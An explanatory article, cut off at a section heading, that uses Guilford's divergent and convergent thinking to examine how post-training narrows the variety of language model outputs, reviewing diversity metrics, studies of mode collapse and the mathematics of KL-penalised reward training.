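# Divergent and Convergent Thinking as an Account of Search in Language Models

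## What Guilford distinguished and how language models are trained to answer

Divergent thinking means producing many varied answers to a question, while convergent thinking means producing the one answer that counts as right. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished the two in the 1950s as part of a classification of human mental abilities. Developers train language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots and coding tools, partly by rewarding good answers. After that training, a model that receives the same question a hundred times will often return the same few answers. Writers on artificial intelligence now use Guilford's distinction to explain this repetition, saying that the rewards have turned the model into a convergent thinker. If so, the change matters wherever people use a model to search for solutions, because repeated answers give them nothing new to try.

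Guilford's terms were divergent production and convergent production, and both were narrower than their popular versions. He used a separate term, evaluation, for judging an existing answer. Popular usage tends to include evaluation in "convergent", which causes much of the confusion about machines.

### Five operations

Guilford (1897–1987) came to the subject by building tests. During the Second World War he directed US Army Air Corps research on selecting pilots, bombardiers and navigators. Comrey (1993), in *Joy Paul Guilford*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, credits his group with identifying about twenty-five separate mental abilities by the end of the war. The group used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for clusters of tests on which the same people do well and treats each cluster as a sign of an underlying ability.

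In his 1950 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Guilford pointed out that conventional intelligence tests contained nothing that measured creativity. He called psychologists' and educators' neglect of the subject "appalling" (quoted in Dacey and Madaus, *Creativity*, 1969). Sisk, in *J.P. Guilford*, highlights the two questions he asked the audience: how to discover creative promise in children and young people, and how to help creative personalities develop.

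A few years later, Guilford developed the scheme that includes divergent and convergent thinking, as a way to sort the abilities he kept finding in his studies. He presented a first version at a conference in Paris in 1955, then published a paper, "The Structure of Intellect", in 1956 and a book-length statement, *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, in 1967. The model is a three-way grid that classifies every mental task by its operation (what the person does), content (the kind of material, such as shapes or word meanings) and product (the form of the result, such as a single item, a class or a relation). Five operations, four contents and six products give 120 cells, each a possible ability. Comrey likens the grid to the periodic table because Guilford used its empty cells to decide which abilities to look for next.

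*Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* (Guilford and Hoepfner, 1966), a report for the Office of Naval Research, defines each operation and lists tests for it. It is the most compact statement of the operations.

| Operation | Definition in 1966 | One of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Discovering, recognising or understanding information | Recognise a word that has lost its vowels |
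| Memory | Retaining information in the form in which the person learned it, and in response to the same cues | Recall the objects pictured on an earlier page |
| Divergent production | Generating information from given information, with the emphasis on "variety and quantity of output from the same source" | List things that are white and edible |
| Convergent production | Generating information from given information, with the emphasis on "unique or conventionally accepted best outcomes" | Put the scrambled pictures of a comic strip in order |
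| Evaluation | Deciding whether information meets a criterion, such as correctness, suitability or desirability | Judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises |

Divergent and convergent production are both defined as generation. They differ in how tightly the starting information constrains the response. In convergent production, according to the report, this information probably "fully determines the response". Solving an equation is convergent production because there is one right answer and the solver has to generate it. Evaluation begins only once there is something to judge.

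Three of the tests illustrate this with almost the same material. In Multiple Grouping, a test of divergent production, people sort a list of words into meaningful groups, then re-sort them into different ones. In Word Grouping, a test of convergent production, they sort twelve common words into exactly four classes, with no word left over. Best Word Class, a test of evaluation, is the only one of the three that supplies the classes. The person picks which of four class names best fits a given object.

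Which operation a test measures depends on what makes it difficult, not on its format. Guilford and Hoepfner list Gestalt Transformation under convergent production, although its five printed options make it resemble a test of judgment. The person has to find the object, or part of an object, that would serve a stated purpose, and the difficulty is in seeing a new use for a familiar thing. Two of their analogy tests are also multiple-choice, but one measures cognition and the other evaluation. In the cognition test, the hard part is seeing how the words are related, while in the evaluation test that relation is fairly obvious and the hard part is choosing between the possible completions. Anyone who wants to say which operation a machine benchmark measures also has to identify what makes it difficult.

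Guilford later split memory in two, which made six operations, and his final version of the grid had 180 cells. Many psychologists came to doubt that the abilities are as distinct as he believed, but his definitions of divergent production, convergent production and evaluation can be used without that claim.

### Bricks, matches and sums

The best-known test of divergent production asks for uses of a common brick. A related test, Alternate Uses, asks for up to six uses of an object such as a newspaper, apart from the usual one. Guilford and Hoepfner give the brick test two scores. The fluency score is the number of uses, and the flexibility score is the number of times the person shifts from one class of use to another between consecutive answers. Someone who writes that a brick can go into a wall, a chimney, a kiln and a garden path has given four uses with no shifts, since all of them are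 building. Someone who writes that it can go into a wall, hold a door open, warm a bed and sharpen a knife has given four uses with three shifts. In Guilford's grid the two scores measure different abilities, so a person can be fluent without being flexible.

Other tests also set a standard of quality. One asks for titles for a short story, and a version of it counts only the clever ones. The person taking the test produces the titles, and the scorer evaluates them.

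A task can call for divergent production even when its answers must meet strict conditions, as two less famous tests show. In Match Problems, test-takers see a pattern of adjoining squares or triangles made of matches. They must take away a set number of matches so that a set number of squares remains, with no stray matches, and do it in as many as four ways. In a made-up example, twelve matches form a two-by-two block of small squares, and two must be removed to leave three squares. Taking the two outer matches from any corner square works, so there are four solutions, and anyone can check each of them by counting.

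Alternate Additions works the same way with numbers. The person gets a set of numbers and a total, and has to reach the total in different ways using only addition. With the numbers 1 to 6, each used at most once, a total of 7 has exactly four solutions: 1+6, 2+5, 3+4 and 1+2+4. Each answer is either right or wrong, but the task is divergent production because the score depends on finding several solutions.

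Like the matches and the sums, a programming exercise with an automatic test suite has a hard check. The suite marks each program right or wrong, and many different programs can pass. So we can't tell from a hard check whether a task calls for one answer or many.

Divergent and convergent production differ in whether a system produces many answers or one. Both differ from evaluation, which judges answers that already exist. These distinctions apply to any system that solves problems, human or otherwise. A system could be good at producing answers but bad at judging them, like a student who has a dozen ideas for a proof but cannot tell which are sound. The reverse is also possible, as with an examiner who can spot every bad proof but has no ideas for one.

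### How the pair became "generate, then select"

Most people encounter the two terms in courses on creative problem solving run by companies and schools. These courses derive from a method that Alex Osborn, who had an advertising firm, published in *Applied Imagination* in 1953. *Effectiveness of Creative Problem Solving Training* (2006) distinguishes the method from brainstorming, its most famous component, which is a tool for boosting divergent thinking in groups. The method models the whole process of creative problem solving, which in Osborn's final version ran from fact-finding through idea-finding to solution-finding.

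A process of this kind then needs a step that reduces the number of ideas. ASCD's *Preparing Creative and Critical Thinkers*, an article for teachers that draws on later writers in Osborn's tradition, describes two complementary ways of thinking. Creative thinking generates many varied possibilities, and critical thinking then organises, refines and ranks them and chooses among them. In everyday use, "convergent" has come to refer to this second phase. The encyclopedia entry *Convergent Thinking* defines it as the ability "to narrow the number of possible solutions to a problem", and some creativity researchers classify the evaluation of new ideas as convergent thinking.

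Narrowing a list of possible solutions is reasonable advice for a workshop, but it requires an existing list, and convergent production in Guilford's sense does not. Guilford would have classed judging the candidates as evaluation, and engineers call picking one of them selection.

The meaning of "divergent" has shifted as well. The Creativity Post's *Most Of What You Know About Divergent Thinking Is Wrong* points out that people now use the word for a single process, thinking up many different responses to a prompt, while Guilford used it for a family of abilities. His grid had room for 24 of them, one for each pairing of content and product, and by June 1966 he and Hoepfner listed 16 as demonstrated. He also did not think that these abilities alone made up creativity. Sisk reports that in his later writing he put transformation, the reworking of what one already knows into new forms, beside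 divergent production, and that the highly creative people his group interviewed rated transformation as more important in their own work.

Guilford worked with the foundation that Osborn and Sidney Parnes set up, and regularly attended its annual institutes. Even so, he kept judging ideas separate from producing them. In Sisk's account, he advised teachers to encourage students to produce alternatives and to show them when to start and stop criticizing. This advice makes sense only if criticism is a separate activity from producing alternatives.

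This shift in meaning causes a practical problem when the terms are applied to language models. "Training has made the model convergent" can mean that the model now generates a single kind of answer, or that it has become good at rejecting bad ones. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and testing them requires different experiments.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works one step at a time. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw is a marker that ends the answer. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of an answer y, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

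p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Given a question, a language model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could write, rather than storing one answer. Each run draws one sample from that distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can differ.

The user can reshape the distribution without changing the model. The usual control is temperature, a number T that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, these become roughly 73, 23 and 4 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. A second control, top-p, limits the choice to the most likely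 tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 95 percent. At a temperature of 0.6, the first two tokens in the example already exceed 95 percent, so the program never chooses the third.

### From base model to assistant

The distribution comes from training, which happens in stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developers have released the data and the intermediate versions along with the final ones. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used those releases to compare thirteen versions, each with about seven billion parameters, or adjustable numbers.

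Training first produces a base model, which learns only to predict text. Most of that text for Olmo 3 was a collection of six trillion tokens. A base model's distribution reflects what might plausibly come next in such a collection, which for an arithmetic question includes wrong answers, digressions and further questions. Post-training is everything developers do after this to turn the model into an assistant. It has three stages in Olmo 3's main lines.

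Supervised fine-tuning comes first. Developers collect example answers and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token in them. Olmo 3 has two assistant lines. For the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the developers used about 2.3 million examples from two other AI models. For the Instruct line, which answers directly, they trained the fine-tuned Think model further on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources.

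The next stage is preference tuning. Each training example is a pair of answers to one prompt, with the better one labelled, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation, with roughly 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples a batch of its own answers to a prompt rather than copying example answers. An automatic check scores them, for instance by comparing a final number with the correct one or by running a program. Training then makes the answers that score above the batch average more probable and the others less probable. Developers often add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes divergence from a reference model, but Olmo 3's developers left it out. They also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model,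 without the two earlier stages, and called the results RL-Zero.

In terms of Guilford's list, the model produces text at each training stage, but the judgment about which text is good comes from outside it, through whoever picked the examples, the labels on the pairs, or the automatic check. The update then changes what the model is likely to produce. A model that reasons in writing may also learn to check its own work if checking earns more reward, but the basic method does not train this separately.

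Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's answers to one prompt on a few kinds of answer. (A mode, in statistics, is a peak of a distribution.) The term describes the shape of the distribution, not the quality of the answers. It applies both to a model that always answers "4" when asked for two plus two, where repetition is harmless, and to a model that writes the same story every time it is asked for one.

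### Counting right answers

Engineers who draw many samples need ways to score the set as well as the single answer. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate of a single try. If each try at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves one time in ten has a pass@16 of about 81 percent. But models with the same average pass@1 over many problems can have very different pass@16 scores. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50 percent, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At sixteen tries, the first model is still at 50 percent, while the second is above 99 percent.

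Pass@k gives credit if any of the k sampled answers is correct, whether or not anyone could identify the correct one. Using that answer requires a verifier, which can be anything that scores or checks candidates, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Majority voting needs no verifier. It samples many answers and returns the most frequent one. If six of sixteen samples agree on the right number and the other ten each give a different wrong number, the vote returns the right number even though most samples were wrong. If three are right and seven give the same wrong number, the vote fails, while pass@16 still records a success. Pass@k therefore measures only whether the model produces a correct answer, while majority voting also involves a crude form of selection based on frequency.

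These scores can differ widely, as results on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, show. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model got 56 percent right with a single answer, and the finished Think model got 93 percent. With sixteen answers per problem, all thirteen models got at least one right on 94 to 97 percent of the problems. Majority voting raised the base model's score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's small gain to the similarity of its answers, since sixteen near-identical answers add no information to a vote. That is surely part of the reason, but a model that already scores 93 percent also has very little room to improve.

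### Counting different answers

Measuring variety is harder, because it requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Exact matching works for final numbers but not for prose. The standard solution is a sentence embedding, in which a separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers. These numbers represent a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their points, so 0 means the same meaning and values near 1 mean unrelated meanings. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, and averaged the distance over all 120 pairs. Across fifteen tasks, from summaries and code to fiction, the average was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for Instruct. The recommended temperature for the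 base model is 1.0, so the shared setting of 0.6 probably reduced its variety and made the gap look smaller than it is in normal use.

An average distance is hard to picture. The Vendi Score turns the same comparisons into an effective number of different answers. It starts from a table of similarities between all n answers, divides the table by n, and takes its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which sum to one and show how the set splits into independent directions of meaning. The score is

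exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The scale runs from 1, for sixteen identical answers, to 16, for sixteen wholly unrelated ones. An even split between two unrelated ideas scores 2, and a split of twelve to four scores about 1.75. The Olmo 3 base model averaged about 3.4 and the finished assistants about 1.8. For short stories, the average fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

Whether variety rises or falls can depend on how it is measured. On the same story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct runs of words. By that measure the Think model's variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more alike even as their wording became more varied. This resembles listing many uses for a brick but rarely changing category, though the procedures are not quite parallel. A person listing uses can see the earlier ones and avoid them, but a model that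 answers sixteen separate times has no access to its previous answers. It does have that access if the user asks for the whole list in one answer.

Wrong answers also count towards variety, so a model that makes many different mistakes will look diverse. Embeddings measure how far apart texts are but don't identify what is missing. On a contested political question, a set of answers could stay equally varied by this measure and still lose one side of the argument, a problem Karouzos and colleagues raise. They also removed the written reasoning before scoring, so their figures measure variety in the final answers but not in the reasoning that led to them.

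## The view that reward training makes models convergent thinkers

The best argument for the view that reward training makes models convergent thinkers is that post-training usually rewards each answer on its own. In Guilford's Alternate Additions test, a person who is asked for different ways to make 7 and writes 3+4 four times has found only one solution. A model that writes 3+4 in every sample gets full marks from an automatic check, and would earn nothing extra for 1+2+4. The training therefore exercises convergent production but does not reward divergent production.

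Several groups of researchers use Guilford's terms in roughly this way. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (2025) describes earlier work on reasoning in language models as focused on "convergent thinking, where the goal is to find a single optimal solution". *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which cites Guilford's 1956 paper, mentions both improving divergent thinking and reducing mode collapse in its title. Agostino makes the strongest claim in *TinyTim* (2025), that training on known problems and their accepted solutions "necessarily produces convergent systems". But Agostino attributes this to the training data and would expect the same result without any reward. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, gives a popular version of the view without the psychological terms, attributing a "severe loss" of diversity or creativity to preference tuning.

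Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, suggest that post-training on convergent tasks may reduce divergent thinking. They compared activity inside language models with brain scans of 170 people thinking of uses for everyday objects. A Llama model tuned on human judgments of creativity kept its resemblance to the brain activity that accompanied more creative answers, while a version trained for reasoning correlated negatively with that activity. This evidence is indirect, because resemblance to brain activity does not measure the variety of a model's answers. The reasoning version had also learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, without any reward training of its own.

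These writers differ in what they mean by "convergent". Ismayilzada and colleagues define it as narrowing down several possibilities, which is closer to selection, and Agostino links it to evaluation. The view is stronger if "convergent" has Guilford's own meaning, which does not imply that training has made models better judges.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how a reward can narrow models' ideas even on an open-ended task. Models were trained with reinforcement learning to propose research ideas, and their reward depended on the results when a system ran those ideas. The models converged on a few ideas that were simple to implement, and their written reasoning became shorter. Ideas with longer reasoning had failed to run more often, probably because they were more complicated, so proposing simple ideas was the safest way to earn reward.

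### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurements of repetition. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The main results cover 25 of the models. The researchers compared the answers by embedding similarity, where 1 means the same meaning. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8.

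Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both produced phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". If each company's quirks caused the narrowing, models from different companies should narrow towards different answers. Similar reward practices or similar training text could explain the agreement. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, listing pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination among the possible causes.

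Part of their study does suggest how rewards could do this. Some preference tuning gets its scores from a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The two agreed less on answers that people considered about equally good. Some of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when answers differ little in quality. But training still acts on the scores, so it can favour one of several equally good answers for no reason that people would recognise.

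The repetition is real but much smaller than Jiang and colleagues' comparison implied. Their baseline was pairs of answers to different requests, which had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. This is a weak baseline because any two answers to the same request share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61 percent of pairs were above 0.8 when answers were compared regardless of idea, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

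Jiang and colleagues had reported that models' metaphors about time formed two visible groups, rivers and weavers. The re-analysis found only one dominant answer. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models, and found a river in 90 percent of them and weaving in 3 percent. The rest were scattered over more than a hundred other comparisons, so the alternatives had not vanished.

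Newer models show the same tendency. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 of them on twelve topics and measured an average similarity of 0.805 within each model. Nobody has a matching set of human answers, and people might choose the river nearly as often as the models do, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

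### The same model before and after training

Researchers have to compare versions of one model to tell whether training causes the repetition seen in finished assistants. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a copy further with reinforcement learning against a reward model, which was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

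The rewarded version's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and closer in embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its more varied starting point, but variety fell further. Their comparison isolates the effect of the reward step well, since both versions had the same fine-tuning. It doesn't measure how much variety the fine-tuning had already removed, and it covers only summaries. In initial tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful differences, perhaps because their measures suit short texts better.

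West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, started from the base model instead, comparing Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, which they call aligned models. Three came from successive stages of Tulu 3, an openly published training recipe, and the fourth was Meta's own assistant. The tasks rewarded unpredictability. In rock paper scissors, for example, each model played 500 ten-round games against a program that could read the model's probabilities and play the best counter-move. In hide and seek, the program searched the hiding place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

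| Version | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference tuning | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, with reinforcement learning as well | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model was the hardest to exploit in both games, as one would expect if the view were right. The results for the individual training stages support the view less well. In hide and seek, the model lost 45 points after supervised fine-tuning and another 36 after preference tuning, while the final reinforcement learning made little difference. Imitating example answers can evidently make a model predictable before any reward training. In rock paper scissors, however, preference tuning caused more of the loss.

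West and Potts found a similar pattern when they asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Over 1,500 draws, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's assistant gave it most of the time. Seven was also the base model's most common answer, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias.

The results changed when the models produced ten numbers in a single reply. Three of the four post-trained 70-billion-parameter versions spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did. Their choices were still not random, because they repeated numbers far less often than they would by chance, but people listing uses for a brick avoid repeats in much the same way. The label "convergent thinker" therefore does not capture how a model can give the same answer in separate conversations and still produce a varied list when asked for one.

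Creative writing is closer to what people mean by divergent thinking. West and Potts had people compare poems on four topics by the base model, the full Tulu model and Meta's assistant. The base model's poem was judged the most original on every topic but never the most pleasant. Overall, people tended to prefer the more pleasant poems, and their preferences had almost no relationship with originality. If the same is true of the people whose judgments train reward models, preference tuning would favour pleasant poems over original ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison used five poems per model on each topic.

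### Chatbots compared with a web search

People also use chatbots to look things up, and for that use the important variety is in the facts they encounter. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 systems on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Each system answered 200 differently worded requests about each topic. The researchers split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then calculated an effective number of different claims, which discounts rare claims much as the Vendi Score discounts near-duplicates.

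Every system produced fewer claims per topic than the top 40 pages of a Google search. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 claims to the search's 3,110, so the search was 18.7 percent more varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7 percent less varied, but on these figures it is about 16 percent less. Giving the models web pages to use widened their answers considerably. Larger models produced a narrower range of claims than smaller ones.

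This comparison does little to support the reward explanation. Forty web pages have many authors, so they would probably be more varied than a single model's output, regardless of its training. Wright and colleagues also did not test base models.

They found that the range of claims grew between late 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Developers were adding more reinforcement learning to post-training during those years, so the finding does not fit a simple rule that more reward training means less variety. Someone who holds the view could reply that newer models know more facts but still approach a problem in the same few ways. This is possible because the study varied the wording of its requests and counted claims, while Jiang and colleagues repeated identical requests and compared whole answers. But anyone who makes this reply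 has to give up the broad claim that models are becoming narrower in everything they write.

### Four predictions

The view that reward training reduces divergent production proposes a cause for models' repetitiveness. Observing the repetition alone doesn't explain it or suggest a remedy. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing fixes for lacking a theory. Researchers found by trial and error that assigning a model different personas gives more varied ideas, but without a theory they cannot tell which personas to choose. The view also implies that the effect should extend to tasks the model was not trained to do, such as hiding from an opponent. Most usefully, it makes four predictions that experiments could disprove.

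1. The reward stage causes the narrowing. If the view is right, variety should fall mainly when rewards begin, and the size of the fall should depend on what they pay for. The prediction fails if imitation does most of the narrowing, as it did in hide and seek. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also notes that variety falls during reinforcement learning "or even SFT", meaning supervised fine-tuning, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the two steps affect different kinds of variety differently. On the other side, *Training Emergent Joint Associations* built Guilford's measures of creativity into the reward itself and reports better storytelling and better code. That suggests the trouble lies in rewarding only the best answer, and that reinforcement learning can also reward variety.

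2. Training removes good alternatives as well as errors. Some narrowing is simply improvement, since measures of variety also count wrong answers. The view needs cases where several answers were good and the model now gives fewer of them. Researchers can look for these by counting distinct correct solutions before and after training, on tasks like Guilford's match puzzles. The poetry contests are suggestive, but the people who found the base model's poems original mostly did not prefer them.

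3. Developers can change variety and accuracy independently. Guilford treated divergent and convergent production as separate abilities, so it should be possible to improve one without harming the other. If every gain in variety costs a matching amount of accuracy, a single dial would describe models just as well as two kinds of thinking. Agostino's experiment looks like a single dial. He trained a small model on answers rewritten in the style of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, and its score on easy science questions was 52 percent, against 80 percent for the model he started from. But strange prose is a crude kind of variety, and one costly method does not rule out a cheaper one.

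4. Separating a generating stage from a choosing stage helps. If rewards narrow what a model produces, developers could leave the generator alone and use the reward only to pick among its answers. Kirk and colleagues tried this by drawing 16 answers from the fine-tuned model and letting the reward model choose the best. On summaries, this beat reinforcement learning with the same reward model, while on general instructions reinforcement learning won. Agostino proposes a similar division of labour, with one model for strange ideas and another to interpret them. However, choosing the best of 16 answers can help almost any model, so an improvement over a single answer would not be enough. The fair test gives a varied generator and a narrow one the same number of attempts and the same judge, and the view predicts that the varied generator will win.

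## The view that the training objective explains the narrowing without psychology

Some researchers explain the narrowing without referring to divergent or convergent thinking. They start from the formula that training maximises, which depends on the rewards, the reference model's probabilities and the strength of the KL penalty. From these they calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer. If the calculated distribution is already narrow, calling the model a convergent thinker adds little to the explanation.

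### What a perfectly trained model would answer

The standard objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty. Write p₀(y) for the probability of answer y under the reference model, p(y) for its probability under the model in training, and R(y) for its reward. For one prompt, the objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p₀(y) )

Both sums run over all possible answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. It is zero when the two models have identical probabilities and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

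To find the best p, define a new distribution

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives R(y) = β ln( p*(y)/p₀(y) ) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

J(p) = β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p*(y) )

The first term does not depend on p. The remaining sum is the divergence between p and p*, which is zero only when they are the same. So p* is the unique optimum, and raising the objective means moving closer to p*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses this equivalence.

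Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave an early statement of this view. They interpreted the optimum of the KL-penalized objective as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They wrote that without the penalty, if one answer has the highest reward, the optimal model gives that answer every time, even if the reward measures quality perfectly and training has explored every alternative. They credited the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. How much diversity it preserves depends on the strength of the penalty and the differences in reward between answers.

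### Small differences in reward

Dividing p* for one answer, a, by p* for another, b, removes Z:

p*(a) / p*(b) = p₀(a) / p₀(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

In the Alternate Additions puzzle, the reference model might write 3+4 nine times as often as 1+2+4. An automatic check gives both answers the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays at 9 to 1 for any β. The optimum is therefore exactly as narrow as the reference model in its choice between these two answers.

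Unequal rewards change the ratio very quickly. In the table, the ratio starts at the same 9 to 1, and one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the other's.

| β | Factor from a gap of 0.1 | Common to rare, if the common answer earns more | Common to rare, if the rare answer earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 66 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 198,000 to 1 | 1 to 2,400 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 2.4 × 10⁴⁴ to 1 | 1 to 3 × 10⁴² |

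At a β of about 0.046, the rare answer's higher reward would offset its rarity. As β falls below that, the answer with the higher reward takes nearly all the probability. The formula gives the same result whether the gap of 0.1 reflects a real difference in quality or an error in a reward model. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models agree less with people about answers of similar quality, so some of these lopsided results probably come from reward model error.

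In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that common training settings specify a concentrated optimum, so a narrow model is the result of successful training. They describe a KL penalty weight (β) of 0.001 as commonly used. With a weak penalty and varied rewards, the highest-reward answer takes most of the probability. When correct answers earn equal rewards, one that the reference model rarely wrote stays just as rare relative to the common ones, whatever the value of β. The argument about varied rewards is stronger, because equal rewards only preserve an existing imbalance.

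A stronger KL penalty would solve the problem if weak penalties were its only cause. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty rules out collapse altogether, because every answer the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero. But a probability of one in 198,000 is also above zero, and a user who draws sixteen answers will almost certainly not see an answer that rare.

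Strong penalties have had mixed results. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried values of β up to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters and compared them with a method that replays correct solutions from earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, the strongest penalty kept far more variety than replay and was slightly more accurate over eight tries (pass@8). On MathIR, it also kept more variety, but its pass@8 was 21 percent, against 82 percent for replay. Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made summaries even more alike. This is harder to explain, because a larger β moves the optimum closer to the reference model, but their model may not have reached the optimum.

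### Paying more for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards instead. Their method sets a threshold for a good answer and picks as an anchor the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every other good answer then gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus:

β × ln( p₀(anchor) / p₀(y) )

In the example, 3+4 is the anchor, and the bonus for 1+2+4 is β ln 9, or about 0.11 at a β of 0.05. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus multiplies the rare answer's probability by nine, so the two answers become equally likely. The method needs no separate measure of diversity. But it equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than of ideas, so an idea with a hundred good phrasings would still get a hundred times the probability of an idea with one.

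In the first test of this, a three-billion-parameter model had to choose 1 or 2 at random, and either number was rewarded if the format was correct. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the training runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. With the rescaled rewards, the model gave the two numbers almost equally often in many runs.

That result supports the remedy better than it supports the explanation, because something other than the optimum narrowed these models. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum under ordinary rewards keeps the starting ratio. Training that reached that optimum would have kept some 2s, and it would never have made 2 the dominant answer, as it became in a minority of runs.

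The gains on realistic tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat and counted the distinct ideas in ten answers to the same prompt. The starting model averaged 4.0 and ordinary training gave 3.9 or 4.0, so there was little narrowing to reverse. Rescaling gave 4.1 with the standard penalty and 4.6 with a variant of it, and a second reward model also scored these answers higher. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.6 stands out. The average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 under every method, with or without rescaling.

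They also applied the method to a model that designs drug molecules. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, the number of different high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task. A measure of broader structural variety did not improve.

### How common answers pull ahead during training

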